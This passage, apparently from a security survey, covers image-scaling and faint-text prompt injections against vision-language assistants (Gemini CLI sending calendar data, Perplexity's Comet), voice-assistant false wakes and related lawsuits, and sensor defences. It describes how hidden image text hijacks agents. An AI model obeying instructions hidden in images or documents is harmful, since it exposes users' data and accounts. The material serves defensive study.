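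Older image classifiers accepted only one image size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so shrinking was almost unavoidable. Newer models are more flexible about size, but *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the products built around them may still shrink the images users upload.

### How a few pixels can carry a second picture

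Suppose software reduces a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block and ignores the other 15. The small picture therefore uses only 750,000 of the original 12 million pixels. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture and leaves most of the large one unchanged.

For example, an attacker could turn one pixel white in every block of a black area. From a normal distance, a person would see dark grey. If the software shrinks the picture by keeping only those pixels, the area becomes solid white.

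This is aliasing, which also occurs in digitised sound. The white dots repeat every four pixels, and the software needs at least two samples per repetition to detect the pattern. It takes only one, so it cannot distinguish the dots from a plain white surface.

Area averaging resists the effect because it replaces each block with the average of all its pixels. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), one white pixel among 15 black ones gives an average of about 16, which is almost black. The attacker would have to turn half the block white to produce even a medium grey of 128, and anyone looking at the original would notice.

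Most software uses methods between these two extremes, which blend a few neighbouring pixels. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020), the first detailed analysis of these attacks, the share r of pixels that affect the small picture has an upper limit. For an image shrunk equally in both directions, it is

$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

where β is the number of times narrower the image becomes and σ is the width, in pixels, of the window that the software examines around each sampling point. The table applies this limit to common methods.

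| Method | Window width | Share used, 4 times narrower | Share used, 8 times narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area averaging | Grows with β | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can therefore hide content more easily in a larger image. Bicubic scaling also gives some pixels in each window much more weight than others, so an attacker can focus on changing those, even when the method uses every pixel.

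Quiring and colleagues found fixed windows in two widely used software libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow. A third, Pillow, widened the window for larger reductions in every method except nearest neighbour. They also asked 36 people what they saw in attack images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture when the image was shrunk more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always noticed it.

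The team also designed attacks for area averaging. These produced the intended small picture every time, but one version typically had to change about half of the pixels, and people could see the hidden picture in the full-size image.

### A sheep that becomes a wolf

*Seeing is Not Believing*, by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, introduced the attack in 2019 with a picture that people saw as a sheep and a classifier labelled as a wolf. Unlike the altered sounds that researchers calculate for a particular audio model, such a picture does not exploit the model, because the classifier correctly labels the shrunken version it receives.

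The team tested image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba's cloud company, Aliyun. None of the companies disclosed how their services shrank images, but few methods and sizes are in common use, so 150 test images were enough to cover the likely combinations. The team then altered 935 pictures of things other than sheep so that each would look like a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat. Azure tagged more than 60% as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

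Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and were working on a fix when the paper came out. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions with the researchers. TU Braunschweig (2020), the German university where Quiring's team worked, said in August that nobody had reported a real attack.

Some pictures are unsuitable because the dots stand out, such as dark dots on a white background. Cropping or blurring an image before shrinking it can also spoil the effect, though an attacker who knows about these steps can sometimes allow for them.

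### Hidden instructions for assistants that can act

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can read words in an image and may follow them as instructions, much as an audio model may follow hidden speech. In August 2025, Trail of Bits exploited this with image scaling.

The researchers gave an apparently harmless image to Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that people operate by typing commands. When the software shrank the image, its dark background turned red and black text became readable. The text was an instruction to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address. Gemini CLI had access to the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects apps, and it sent the data without the user's confirmation because the default configuration approved every action automatically. It also had no preview that might have revealed the text.

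The scaling attack worked on several other products too:

- Gemini's website and its programming interface
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio showed the original image, not the shrunken one, so a user who checked would have seen nothing wrong. Trail of Bits had to work out how each product scaled images before attacking it. Its article gives no success rates.

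The article also includes no response from Google or Genspark. In October 2025 Google declined to fix a related flaw in which Gemini reads text characters that users cannot see, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025). That decision concerned text, so it does not show what Google did about images.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to automate the attack in *Chameleon*, a small follow-up that used repeated trial and error on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reported success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 with another, but their abstract gives 84.5%. They used only 20 images and reported identical percentages for how often the model gave any unintended classification or response. The results are therefore weak evidence that Gemini followed hidden instructions.

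### Large letters disguised as texture

The most informative test from 2026, reported in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), hid text in a different way. An image generator formed an instruction from the light and dark patches of a busy scene, such as foliage or woven cloth. At full size, the fine texture disguises the letters. Shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the letters, like a picture that makes sense only from across a room.

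The team made 300 images, each 512 pixels wide, and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if a model reported the instruction in the shrunken image but not in the full-size one.

| Width after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues chose an image width of 64 pixels, about the size of an icon, as a stress test and did the shrinking themselves, so the main result does not show that any product is vulnerable. The test also compared only the models' outputs, and a person might be able to read some of the letters in the original.

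Models seldom followed the hidden instructions they detected. When the team put the images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden text 68% of the time but took a harmful action in 4.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% in the baseline test. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. With 300 cases, these increases amount to five or six more harmful actions per model.

Area averaging prevents aliasing, but it offers little protection here because these letters consist of large patches that any faithful reduction preserves. In a separate test with 100 images, averaging lowered the attack success rate only from 68% to 67%.

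### Text too faint to notice

An attacker can also hide text without relying on shrinking, by making it nearly the same colour as the background. Software represents each colour as numbers, so it can detect a small difference that a person would overlook.

In October 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib demonstrated an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They put faint light blue text on a yellow background in a web page. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to its language model with the question. The model treated the hidden text as an instruction and used the browser's tools to carry it out.

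This attack requires the user to take a screenshot of the right page. But the assistant works inside the user's browser, so it may have access to email, banking and other accounts where the user is already logged in. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and they describe a demonstration without reporting a success rate.

They reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October, without mentioning a reply or a fix. After an earlier report from Brave about hidden text in web pages, Perplexity had released a patch within days, but further testing showed that it was incomplete, according to Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*.

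In a similar demonstration in 2026 by the security company DeepKeep, a picture that looked blank made a model create an extra administrator account (Antipov, 2026, *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*). Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, reports that instructions in an image file could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. TechNews (2026), in *惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密*, attributes this partly to the assistants being less cautious with images than with code.

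Such attacks may work more easily on models that are better at reading text. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found that placing text in images was particularly effective against large models and needed less computing power than calculating small changes to the pixels.

Documents can contain text that does not appear on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with a sixth problem that was invisible to readers but present in the file's text. Both assistants solved it. This case involves neither shrinking nor faint colours, but here too the software worked on material that the user did not know was there.

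### Remedies

The simplest way to prevent image-scaling attacks is not to shrink images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead, so that the person and the model get the same picture. This is inconvenient for services that accept phone photographs, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues considered a strict size rule impractical for many websites.

If a product has to shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the shrunken version, even in command-line tools. A preview would have shown the text in the Gemini CLI attack to anyone who looked. A preview does not help when an assistant opens images by itself while browsing, and faint text would be just as hard to notice in it.

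Developers can also change the scaling software. Area averaging is the easiest option, although it can blur details. Quiring and colleagues developed a filter that replaces each pixel the software will sample with a typical value from its neighbours. In their tests, the filter stopped every standard attack, and in nearly every setup at least 99% of normal images kept the same classification. Attackers who knew about the filter could get past it only by changing so much of the image that people usually noticed.

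These methods work against sparse sampling, but not against the large letters used by Zhao and colleagues. The team built a detector for those, called ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size image with nine reduced versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%. After the team adapted the attack to avoid detection, ScaleGuard still lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15% on 40 new images.

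ScaleGuard rejected none of 110 harmless images, but a busy service would need a much larger test to estimate how often it rejects harmless images by mistake. ScaleGuard also examines ten versions of every upload, and the team did not measure the delay. Other detectors look for signs of the original pixel-based attack. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that their detectors work well even when only a small part of the picture changes. This is useful because a hidden instruction may fill only one corner.

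According to Trail of Bits, the strongest protection is to limit what an assistant can do. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action, such as sending calendar data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. This limit also protects against faint text, because it does not depend on detecting the instruction. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend keeping an assistant's browsing separate from the user's ordinary browsing, which would leave a hijacked assistant with fewer accounts to misuse.

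## What has happened outside the laboratory

Most documented incidents with voice devices have been accidents, in which a device obeyed a television, misheard a conversation or made recordings that a stranger later listened to. There is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using ultrasound, a laser or infrared light to control someone else's device, but victims would find such an attack hard to recognise.

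### Television and advertisements in 2017

In January 2017 the San Diego television station CW6 reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a dollhouse through her family's Amazon Echo. A presenter repeated the order on air, including the word "Alexa", and viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to buy one. The harm was slight, since Amazon asked customers to confirm purchases and let them return accidental orders for free. The devices had detected the word "Alexa" correctly but could not tell a presenter from an owner.

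Burger King used the same weakness on purpose in April. An actor in a 15-second television advertisement asked "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" so that viewers' Google Home speakers would read out Wikipedia's description of the product. People soon added false ingredients to the article. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, and Burger King then released versions that got around the block.

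The advertisement did no lasting harm, but it was a deliberate command to strangers' devices in many homes at once, sent without any equipment nearby. It made the news within a day because everyone could hear it.

### Laughter and an unintended message in 2018

In early 2018 Echo owners reported being frightened when Alexa laughed for no apparent reason, in one case while the owner was falling asleep. Amazon said in March that the devices sometimes misheard the command "Alexa, laugh". It changed the command to "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is harder to mishear, and made Alexa say that it could laugh before laughing.

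A more serious case followed in May, when the Seattle station KIRO reported that an Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's conversation about hardwood floors and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned to warn them. Amazon explained the message as a series of mistakes:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the Echo.
2. The Echo interpreted later speech as a request to send a message.
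3. It asked aloud who should receive the message and took part of the conversation for a name in the contact list.
4. It asked the couple to confirm the name and heard "right".

The wife said she had heard no such questions, and the public has only Amazon's account of the sequence. That account is plausible, because even a rare accident will happen regularly across enough devices. If ten million speakers each had two or three false wakes a month, and one false wake in a million led to an unintended message, the speakers would send 20 to 30 such messages a month. The case also showed a limit of confirmation questions, since a speaker can pick up a "yes" from the same conversation that woke it by mistake.

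### The people who listened

Until 2019 few owners of voice-controlled devices knew that employees and contractors listened to some recordings to check and improve speech recognition. In April that year Bloomberg revealed that Amazon used such reviewers. In July the Flemish broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, and judged that 153 of them should never have been made. Later that month a contractor told the *Guardian* that Siri's reviewers regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often after accidental activations.

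Apple and Google paused their review programmes. Apple later apologised and said it would keep recordings for review only if users opted in, while Amazon let users opt out. The first lawsuit against Apple came on 7 August 2019, less than two weeks after the *Guardian*'s report, according to *Apple Hit with Class Action*.

In 2026 contractors in Nairobi who reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses said they had watched people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. Fortune (2026) reports that one pair, left on a bedside table, recorded the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it. Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its assistant, that its privacy policy states this, and that it filters the material first. Two users sued in March over what Meta did with footage. A separate case from October concerns recordings that nobody had asked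 the glasses to make.

### Meta's glasses in October 2026

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have microphones, a camera and an AI assistant that wakes when the wearer says "Hey Meta". In October 2026 an owner wrote on Reddit that audio recordings and transcripts of ordinary conversations had appeared in the Meta AI app, although nobody had said the phrase. The owner said this had happened with three pairs from two generations of the product, and that a notification light inside the frame sometimes came on during conversations with other people.

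Keverenge (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta users report glasses listening without 'Hey Meta'*, found several other owners who described similar activations. Android Authority, which published the article, had not reproduced the fault and had no evidence that it was widespread. Meta's support staff advised the first owner to turn off microphone and camera permissions, delete the voice history and disable automatic updates, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). The owner objected that these steps would disable the glasses' main functions without explaining the problem.

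On 13 October Meta told Android Authority that "this issue has been resolved" and that people could review and delete their voice logs. The statement did not give a cause, the number of people affected or how long the problem had lasted. TechSpot's headline presents the statement as an admission that the glasses had recorded without the wake phrase, which goes a little further than what Meta said.

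The owner's settings do not establish the cause. The owner had turned off "Respond without Hey Meta", so the glasses should have responded only after hearing "Hey Meta". But the wake-word detector was still running and could have misheard ordinary speech.

The owner said the behaviour began after a firmware update, which is better evidence of a software fault. A single faulty microphone is also unlikely because three pairs were involved. But the update might have introduced a bug that starts a recording when the detector has found nothing, or it might have made the detector more prone to false detections. The recordings could help to distinguish the two, since a false detection should leave something that sounds like "Hey Meta" near the start of each one. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

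A third possibility is that the glasses misheard a different phrase. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*, some commands need no wake phrase, such as "pause music" while music is playing. Meta has not said whether this feature played a part.

On 19 October a California man filed a proposed class action, Subia v. Meta Platforms, in a federal court in the state. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026), he bought his glasses in Sacramento in January 2026 and wore them every day, including during discussions with doctors and banks. He says that his voice log now includes some conversations for which he never triggered the glasses, and that before buying them he had understood that they recorded only when triggered.

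The complaint alleges a breach of California's wiretapping law and seeks $5,000 per violation. It describes the cause of the recordings as unknown. The allegations are unproven, and by 27 November the court's docket showed no response from Meta. According to the complaint, Meta sold more than 7 million pairs of camera-equipped glasses in the past year, so even a rare fault could have affected many people.

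The proposed class covers only people who bought Meta's glasses. The people they talked to are in a weaker position, because they have no voice log to check and would probably not see a light on the inside of someone else's glasses. Buyers accepted Meta's terms, but a friend or doctor talking to them may not have known that the glasses had a microphone.

### Apple and Google pay to settle

The 2019 revelations led to long lawsuits against Apple and Google, and both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The table compares the settlements.

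| | Apple (Siri) | Google (Google Assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period covered | September 2014 to December 2024 | May 2016 to March 2026 |
| Final approval | September 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Payment to each claimant | About $8 per device | About $18 to $56 for buyers, $2 to $10 for people recorded |
| Status of payments | Began in January 2026 | Awaiting entry of judgment as of 19 October 2026 |

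Sources give four different dates for the final approval of Apple's settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reports an order on 4 September 2025. The court record, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), contains an amended order that the judge signed on 22 September. A later filing, *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Strike Docket Entry No. 412* (Docket Alarm), confirms that the second order amended the first.

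Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* dates the settlement's final approval to 14 October. *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, from Lowey, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, dates it to 16 October. The amended order left lawyers' fees and the formal judgment for later, so these dates may refer to one of those steps. An objector appealed in November but withdrew the appeal within two weeks.

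Apple's settlement covers owners whose private conversations Apple obtained, or shared with others, because Siri woke by mistake. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to explain on a web page how users can opt in to having their recordings stored, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had also accused Apple of sharing data with advertisers. The case settled before a trial could test that claim.

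In the Google case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company used accidental recordings to improve its speech recognition and sent some to outside reviewers. They also alleged that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could activate devices. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Google denies all the allegations and that the court had not decided who was right.

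*Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. The judge overruled seven objections and awarded the lawyers one-third of the fund, about $22.7 million, plus $1 million in costs. The four named plaintiffs get $5,000 each, half of what they asked for.

Under the Google Assistant settlement, the people whose conversations Google recorded get the least. A claimant receives four points for each Google device they bought, up to three devices, but one point for being recorded. This reflects the strength of the claims in court. Before the settlement, the judge had let buyers sue as a group over broken promises but refused to let people who were accidentally recorded do the same. More than 69,000 consumers had left the class by February 2025 to pursue private arbitration, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant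 Privacy Litigation*.

### Did Amazon deceive its customers?

Garner v. Amazon has gone further than the Apple and Google cases because a judge has ruled on the evidence. The plaintiffs either registered an Alexa device themselves or live with one that somebody else registered. On 31 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the claims that Amazon had deceived its customers, but let three plaintiffs who had not registered a device continue with wiretap claims over false wakes.

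On deception, the plaintiffs argued that Amazon had failed to disclose several things:

- how often false wakes happen
- that a device also uploads a moment of sound from before the wake word
- that Amazon keeps and uses false-wake recordings even after its servers recognise the mistake
- that deleting a recording does not delete its transcript

Amazon answered that it had told customers about these practices. The judge agreed on the first two points. Customers learned during registration that false wakes could happen, and Amazon's published FAQ had mentioned the earlier sound since 2014. Amazon employees called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally, but there was no evidence that the company had told customers this.

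The judge did not clear Amazon on the other two points, but assumed for the sake of argument that its statements about keeping false-wake recordings had been misleading for some of the period and that it had broken its promise to delete recordings. The claims failed because the plaintiffs could not show that this had harmed them. Nobody at Amazon had reviewed their false wakes, none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete a recording, and they offered no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading. In a separate case in 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings and failed to honour parents' deletion requests.

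The judge described Amazon's answers to common questions as easy to find and clearly written. But more than half of the owners in the 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues did not know they could review their recordings online. The main question in law is whether the published information would mislead a reasonable reader, not whether most customers know it.

The plaintiffs asked the judge in April to reinstate the deception claim, arguing that the ruling had ignored competing evidence, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Amazon opposed the request in May.

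### Can one person consent for a household?

Wiretap laws protect conversations from interception without consent, but federal law requires only one party's consent to a recording. When someone gives Alexa a command, Amazon is a party to the conversation, so those recordings are lawful. A false wake is different because the people recorded are talking to each other, not to Amazon.

Amazon argued that whoever registers a device accepts its terms for everyone who uses it. The judge rejected this as a general rule, since using an appliance someone else bought does not make a person a party to the contract. One plaintiff still lost, because he had bought the device with his wife and authorised her to set it up for both of them, which bound him to the terms she accepted.

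Amazon also argued that people who live with Alexa know it records and therefore consent by staying near it. Amazon relied on a 2002 case in which Washington's supreme court held that a man had consented to the recording of his emails and chat messages because he knew the software could store them. The judge accepted the comparison for commands but not for false wakes, which capture speech not meant for any device. Policies published online did not prove that Lorlie Tesoriero, the plaintiff from Washington state, knew her private conversations might be recorded.

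But the judge held that Tesoriero had consented to any recordings made after she sued in 2021, because by then she knew about false wakes and still lived with the device. Under this reasoning, people lose protection as they learn how the device behaves, even if someone else in the home insists on keeping it.

Two further disputes remain for trial. The first is whether a false wake captures a "private conversation". Amazon argued that most of these recordings are too short or garbled to count, and the judge saw some merit in this but said that someone would have to examine each recording. The second is whether Amazon intended the recordings. Federal law covers only intentional interception, and Amazon says that accidents are not intentional. The judge noted that Amazon sold the devices knowing that about one recording in a hundred was a false wake. A jury may therefore have to decide whether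 Amazon intended recordings that it did not want but knew would keep happening.

These claims pose limited financial risk to Amazon for now. In July 2025 the judge certified a class of people who had registered devices but refused to certify one for people who had not, because their claims raised too many individual questions. The three remaining plaintiffs can therefore sue only for themselves. In the Google case too, the people with the clearest privacy complaint were the hardest to group into a class.

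### Has anyone used these attacks maliciously?

Public vulnerability records include some of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. In 2017 the US government's industrial security team issued an alert about accelerometers that respond to sound, following work by Trippel and colleagues. Since 2023 the US National Vulnerability Database has had an entry for Echo Dots that accept commands between 16 and 22 kHz. These records establish that the weaknesses exist but are not evidence that criminals have used them.

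The closest documented case to inaudible commands being used on the public involved tracking. In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers about SilverPush code that could use a phone's microphone to detect inaudible tones in television advertisements and so work out what the owner was watching. The company said it did not use the system in the United States. The tones gave the phone no commands, and its microphone recorded them accurately, so this was not signal injection. But the case shows that a business was interested in using inaudible sound, and the evidence came from the code rather than from anyone hearing the tones.

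Visible attacks on cameras are easier to document. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, people aimed laser pointers at police and their cameras, and news photographers captured the beams. Invisible light from car lidar has also reportedly ruined phone cameras, but by accident.

How much the lack of reported attacks proves depends on how likely each attack is to become public. For that to happen, somebody has to notice that something went wrong, identify the cause correctly and publish it. If the chance of all three is d, and n attacks happen independently, the chance that none of them becomes public is

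$$P = (1 - d)^n$$

Suppose there had been 50 attacks. If one attack in ten became public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.5%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had been fewer than 50. If only one in a thousand did, that chance would be 95%, and a lack of reports would be very weak evidence. Even at that rate, 5,000 attacks would probably have produced at least one report. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread use but weak evidence against a few targeted attacks.

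Nobody has measured d, but it is probably small, because the victim of a silent command may suspect only a stray touch or a software bug. A driver whose car braked for an infrared light would probably blame the software, which sometimes brakes needlessly even without an attack. Someone who lost money would be more likely to investigate, but might suspect a stolen password first.

The history of accidental recordings supports this, because victims usually learned nothing unless the accident left a trace they could see. Devices had been uploading private conversations for years before contractors described the recordings to journalists in 2019. The couple in Portland found out because the recipient phoned them, and the owner of the Meta glasses found out because the app kept a log.

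Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Ultrasound and lasers reach only devices that are nearby or in view, whereas someone in another country can send a fraudulent email to millions of people. Ultrasound makes more sense against one chosen person, such as a politician or an executive, but attacks of that kind are also the least likely to appear in public reports.

Companies may already have some evidence in their archives. A voice assistant stores a successful ultrasonic command as an ordinary request, and the recording may contain the unusual low-frequency energy that Roy, Shen and colleagues identified. Near-infrared light can leave a magenta glow in a car's video. Amazon, Google, Apple and the carmakers could check the recordings they still hold for these signs, but none is known to have published results from such a search.

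## Defences against injected signals

The traces that companies could look for in old recordings can also reveal an attack while it is happening. Designers can try to block the signal before it reaches the sensor, or limit what a device does after it accepts a false command. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' tests, but few of those tests included an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

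### Blocking ultrasound at the microphone

Phones and smart speakers already filter out ultrasound, but only after the amplifier, when part of it has already become speech. Filtering before the amplifier would prevent the amplifier's distortion. However, Ning, Wang and Tang point out that built-in microphones are usually sealed chips with no room for extra parts, and that an external filter would need its own sound sensor and power supply. An earlier filter also would not prevent distortion in the microphone's membrane, which occurs before the signal reaches any circuit.

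Manufacturers could instead design microphones that respond less to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus, for example, has a low-gain amplifier and largely resisted two of the attacks described earlier, though Apple may not have had security in mind. The DolphinAttack team also proposed, but did not build, a circuit that would measure the ultrasound before the filter, work out the hidden command and subtract it from the recording.

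MetaGuardian, the 2025 design by Ning, Wang and Tang, is a 3D-printed cover that fits over the microphone and needs no power or software. It contains small cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency:

$$f_0 = \frac{v}{4(h+r)}$$

Here v is the speed of sound, h is the depth of the cavity and r is the radius of its neck. If h and r add up to 3.4 millimetres, the cavity absorbs sound at about 25 kHz.

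One cavity normally blocks a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Ning, Wang and Tang placed three cavities of different depths a tenth of a millimetre apart. At that spacing the cavities influence one another, which in simulations widened each one's band almost fourfold. Less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. If that figure refers to amplitude, the recovered speech would fall to about 2% of its original strength, because it depends on the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, the same relationship that limits an attacker's range.

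The team recreated three ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks and tested the cover on nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. At the longest ranges reported for the original attacks, the cover blocked every attempt. This was a fairly easy test, since one attack had worked only half the time at that range even without a cover. At half a metre, the cover blocked more than 93% of attempts. If 7% got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 30% of the time.

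With the cover on, the devices still recognised ordinary commands from 20 volunteers. The cover also blocked a 60-milliwatt laser from five angles, and a second structure inside it distorted the altered recordings that attackers use to fool speech recognisers.

The cover's main drawback is its bulk. The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 millimetres, and a smart speaker needs a separate cover for each microphone. The cover may also interfere with features that use ultrasound to detect gestures or nearby objects. Ning, Wang and Tang acknowledge that it does not stop radio interference and that an attacker who switches between frequencies could get past it. They did not test attacks through a tabletop. The cover might not stop these, because SurfingAttack still worked when researchers plugged the microphone's opening.

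### Blocking infrared light at the camera

Kühr and colleagues tested an infrared filter by photographing their spinning display with two versions of the same image sensor. Two sign classifiers misread every picture taken without the filter and correctly read every picture taken with it. The filter works whatever software the car uses, and it should also stop other infrared attacks on cameras.

At 2021 price estimates, filters for six cameras would cost $600 to $900 per car. The filters would also worsen the cameras' vision on every dark road, which a carmaker has to weigh against the risk of a rare attack. Zimmer and colleagues mention newer sensor designs that may give more accurate colours by day while staying sensitive to infrared at night, which could make this choice easier.

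An attacker can also switch to visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a second display with coloured LEDs, and a blue, cyan or magenta circle made the software misread a stop sign in every frame at 5 to 20 metres. An infrared filter would not stop this attack, but drivers and pedestrians could see the light and report it.

### Traces in a recording

Roy, Shen and colleagues look for v², the squared copy of the speech that an ultrasonic command leaves in a recording. They measure the energy below 50 Hz, where a voice has almost none, and check whether it rises and falls with the speech, as it should if both came from the same ultrasonic signal. They also check whether the waveform is lopsided, because a squared signal is never negative, while ordinary speech swings about equally in both directions.

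An attacker could add low-frequency noise so that the energy below 50 Hz no longer follows the speech. But the noise would increase that energy, which is itself a warning sign. In tests, the detector worked well in noisy surroundings and against attackers who tried to hide the traces.

Detecting injected commands from measurements of the recorded sound may not work equally well on every device. Ning, Wang and Tang recorded the same ultrasonic command 30 times on several devices and calculated three similar measures. The lopsidedness varied by 81% between devices, and the attack's combined score resembled that of normal speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. They tested only one command, and their own product competes with this method. A manufacturer could set a separate threshold for each model, since it knows which microphone the model contains.

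Outside developers cannot easily add such a detector because smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei do not give them access to the microphone's audio. The manufacturer would have to install it.

The DolphinAttack team built a simpler detector that looks for differences in the 500 to 1,000 Hz range. In a test, it correctly identified all seven attacks and all seven normal recordings. This is weak evidence, because a detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The recordings also all contained the same phrase, "Hey Siri", in computer-generated voices.

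Newer attacks may be harder to detect. The team that sent long prompts in near-ultrasound corrected for distortion in advance, which makes the words clearer but might also reduce the signs used to detect an attack.

### Traces in a picture

Kühr and colleagues wrote a program that detects their infrared display from its colour. It finds overexposed spots and checks whether the area around each one has more very bright red and blue pixels than green ones. The program detected between 55% and 99% of attack pictures, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal pictures. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 27,000 in 15 minutes, so this rate could mean several false alarms an hour. The colour pattern differs between sensors, so each sensor model would need its own version of the program.

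Zimmer and colleagues designed a detector for their own attack, which projects a pattern of small squares onto a sign. An image-analysis model divides the picture into separate shapes, and the detector raises an alarm if there are too many. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% when the camera was still and 25% when it was moving. The team chose the alarm thresholds using the same pictures they tested the detector on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

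The detector would probably miss an attack that adds only one large shape, such as the circle on the spinning display. In simulations, the projected squares still fooled the classifier more than 60% of the time when defenders used more general methods, either smoothing the picture or training the classifier on attack pictures.

Comparing successive frames may not help either. In one of the driving tests, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 162 of 163 frames. A system that looks for sudden changes could treat such a steady mistake as a reliable reading.

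### Pixels that should always be dark

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque layer. Light never reaches these pixels, so the camera uses their readings as its reference for black. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose that cameras also use these readings to detect radio interference, which disturbs the dark pixels along with the rest of the picture. Light from the scene cannot cause that change in the dark pixels.

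During attacks, the standard deviation of the dark pixels' values, a measure of how much they vary, rose from 1.5 to 40.4 on average. The team set an alarm to go off when the standard deviation passed a threshold. The table shows the error rate at the threshold where the camera misses attacks as often as it raises false alarms.

| Image sensor | Error rate |
|---|---|
| IMX708 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 1.2% |
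| OV5647 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 4.2% |

The check takes about 0.14 milliseconds per picture on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and needs no new hardware.

The team covered ordinary pixels with opaque material to stand in for real dark pixels, which most manufacturers do not let outsiders access. The covered pixels should behave almost identically. The antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres away. At 20 centimetres, the interference no longer visibly changed the picture and the covered pixels looked normal.

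Zhang, Yang and colleagues also claim a provable security guarantee. They calculate the chance that an attack escapes detection as

$$P = N(\theta - \delta)^r$$

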